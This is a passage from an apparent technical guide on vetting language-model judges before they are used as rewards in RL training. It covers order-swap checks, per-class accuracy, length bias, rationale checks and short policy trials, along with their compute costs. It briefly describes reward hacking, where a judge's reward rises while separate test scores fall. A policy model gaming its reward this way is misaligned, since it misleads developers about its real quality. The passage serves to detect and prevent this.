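| Run each pair in both orders | A high flip rate, or accuracy that depends on where the better response appears | Twice as many judgments, but no new labels |
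| Measure accuracy on each class and kind of question | Mostly wrong verdicts on one class or kind | No extra judgments on an existing test, but about 4,000 labelled answers to find 200 wrong ones if 5% are wrong |
| Test length-controlled pairs in both directions | Much lower accuracy when the better response is shorter, or when it is longer | Nine judgments per RM-Bench prompt, or the work of writing and checking new pairs |
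| Check the rationales of correct verdicts | More rationales that miss the decisive reason than before training | Reference reasons and one extra model call for each of roughly 800 correct verdicts per version of the judge |
| Train a policy briefly | The judge's reward rises while separate test scores fall | From a few hours on one GPU to more than 1,000 GPU-hours |

The first check is worth running even if the judge's training rewarded consistency. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a bonus for being right in both orders, but later realized that it had practically no effect. The bonus multiplied every correct reward in a group by the same factor, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor.

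For the second check, Yue and Vance suggest sampling answers from the untrained policy and having the judge score those that the policy gives consistently. If the judge rejects most answers of one kind, the policy will probably stop giving them. Sampling 32 answers to each of 750 questions takes 24,000 short outputs, fewer than the judge calls in one of their training runs.

The computing time needed for a trial run varies widely. Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours each on a single L4, a small data-centre GPU. Liu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs for 1,200 steps with a reasoning judge. At that rate, a 200-step trial would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. Comparing every pair of responses, instead of scoring each one, made their training about six times slower.

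During the trial, the developer should track response length, refusals for each type of question, the language of the answers, and scores on tests that a program can grade. People should also read a sample of the outputs, because a second language model reviewing them may reward the same faults as the judge.

A short trial can show that a judge is unsuitable, but it can't establish that the judge is safe to use in a longer run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained with the successful reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped, so a 200-step trial would have missed the jump. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurements throughout the full run and keep earlier versions of the policy to return to.
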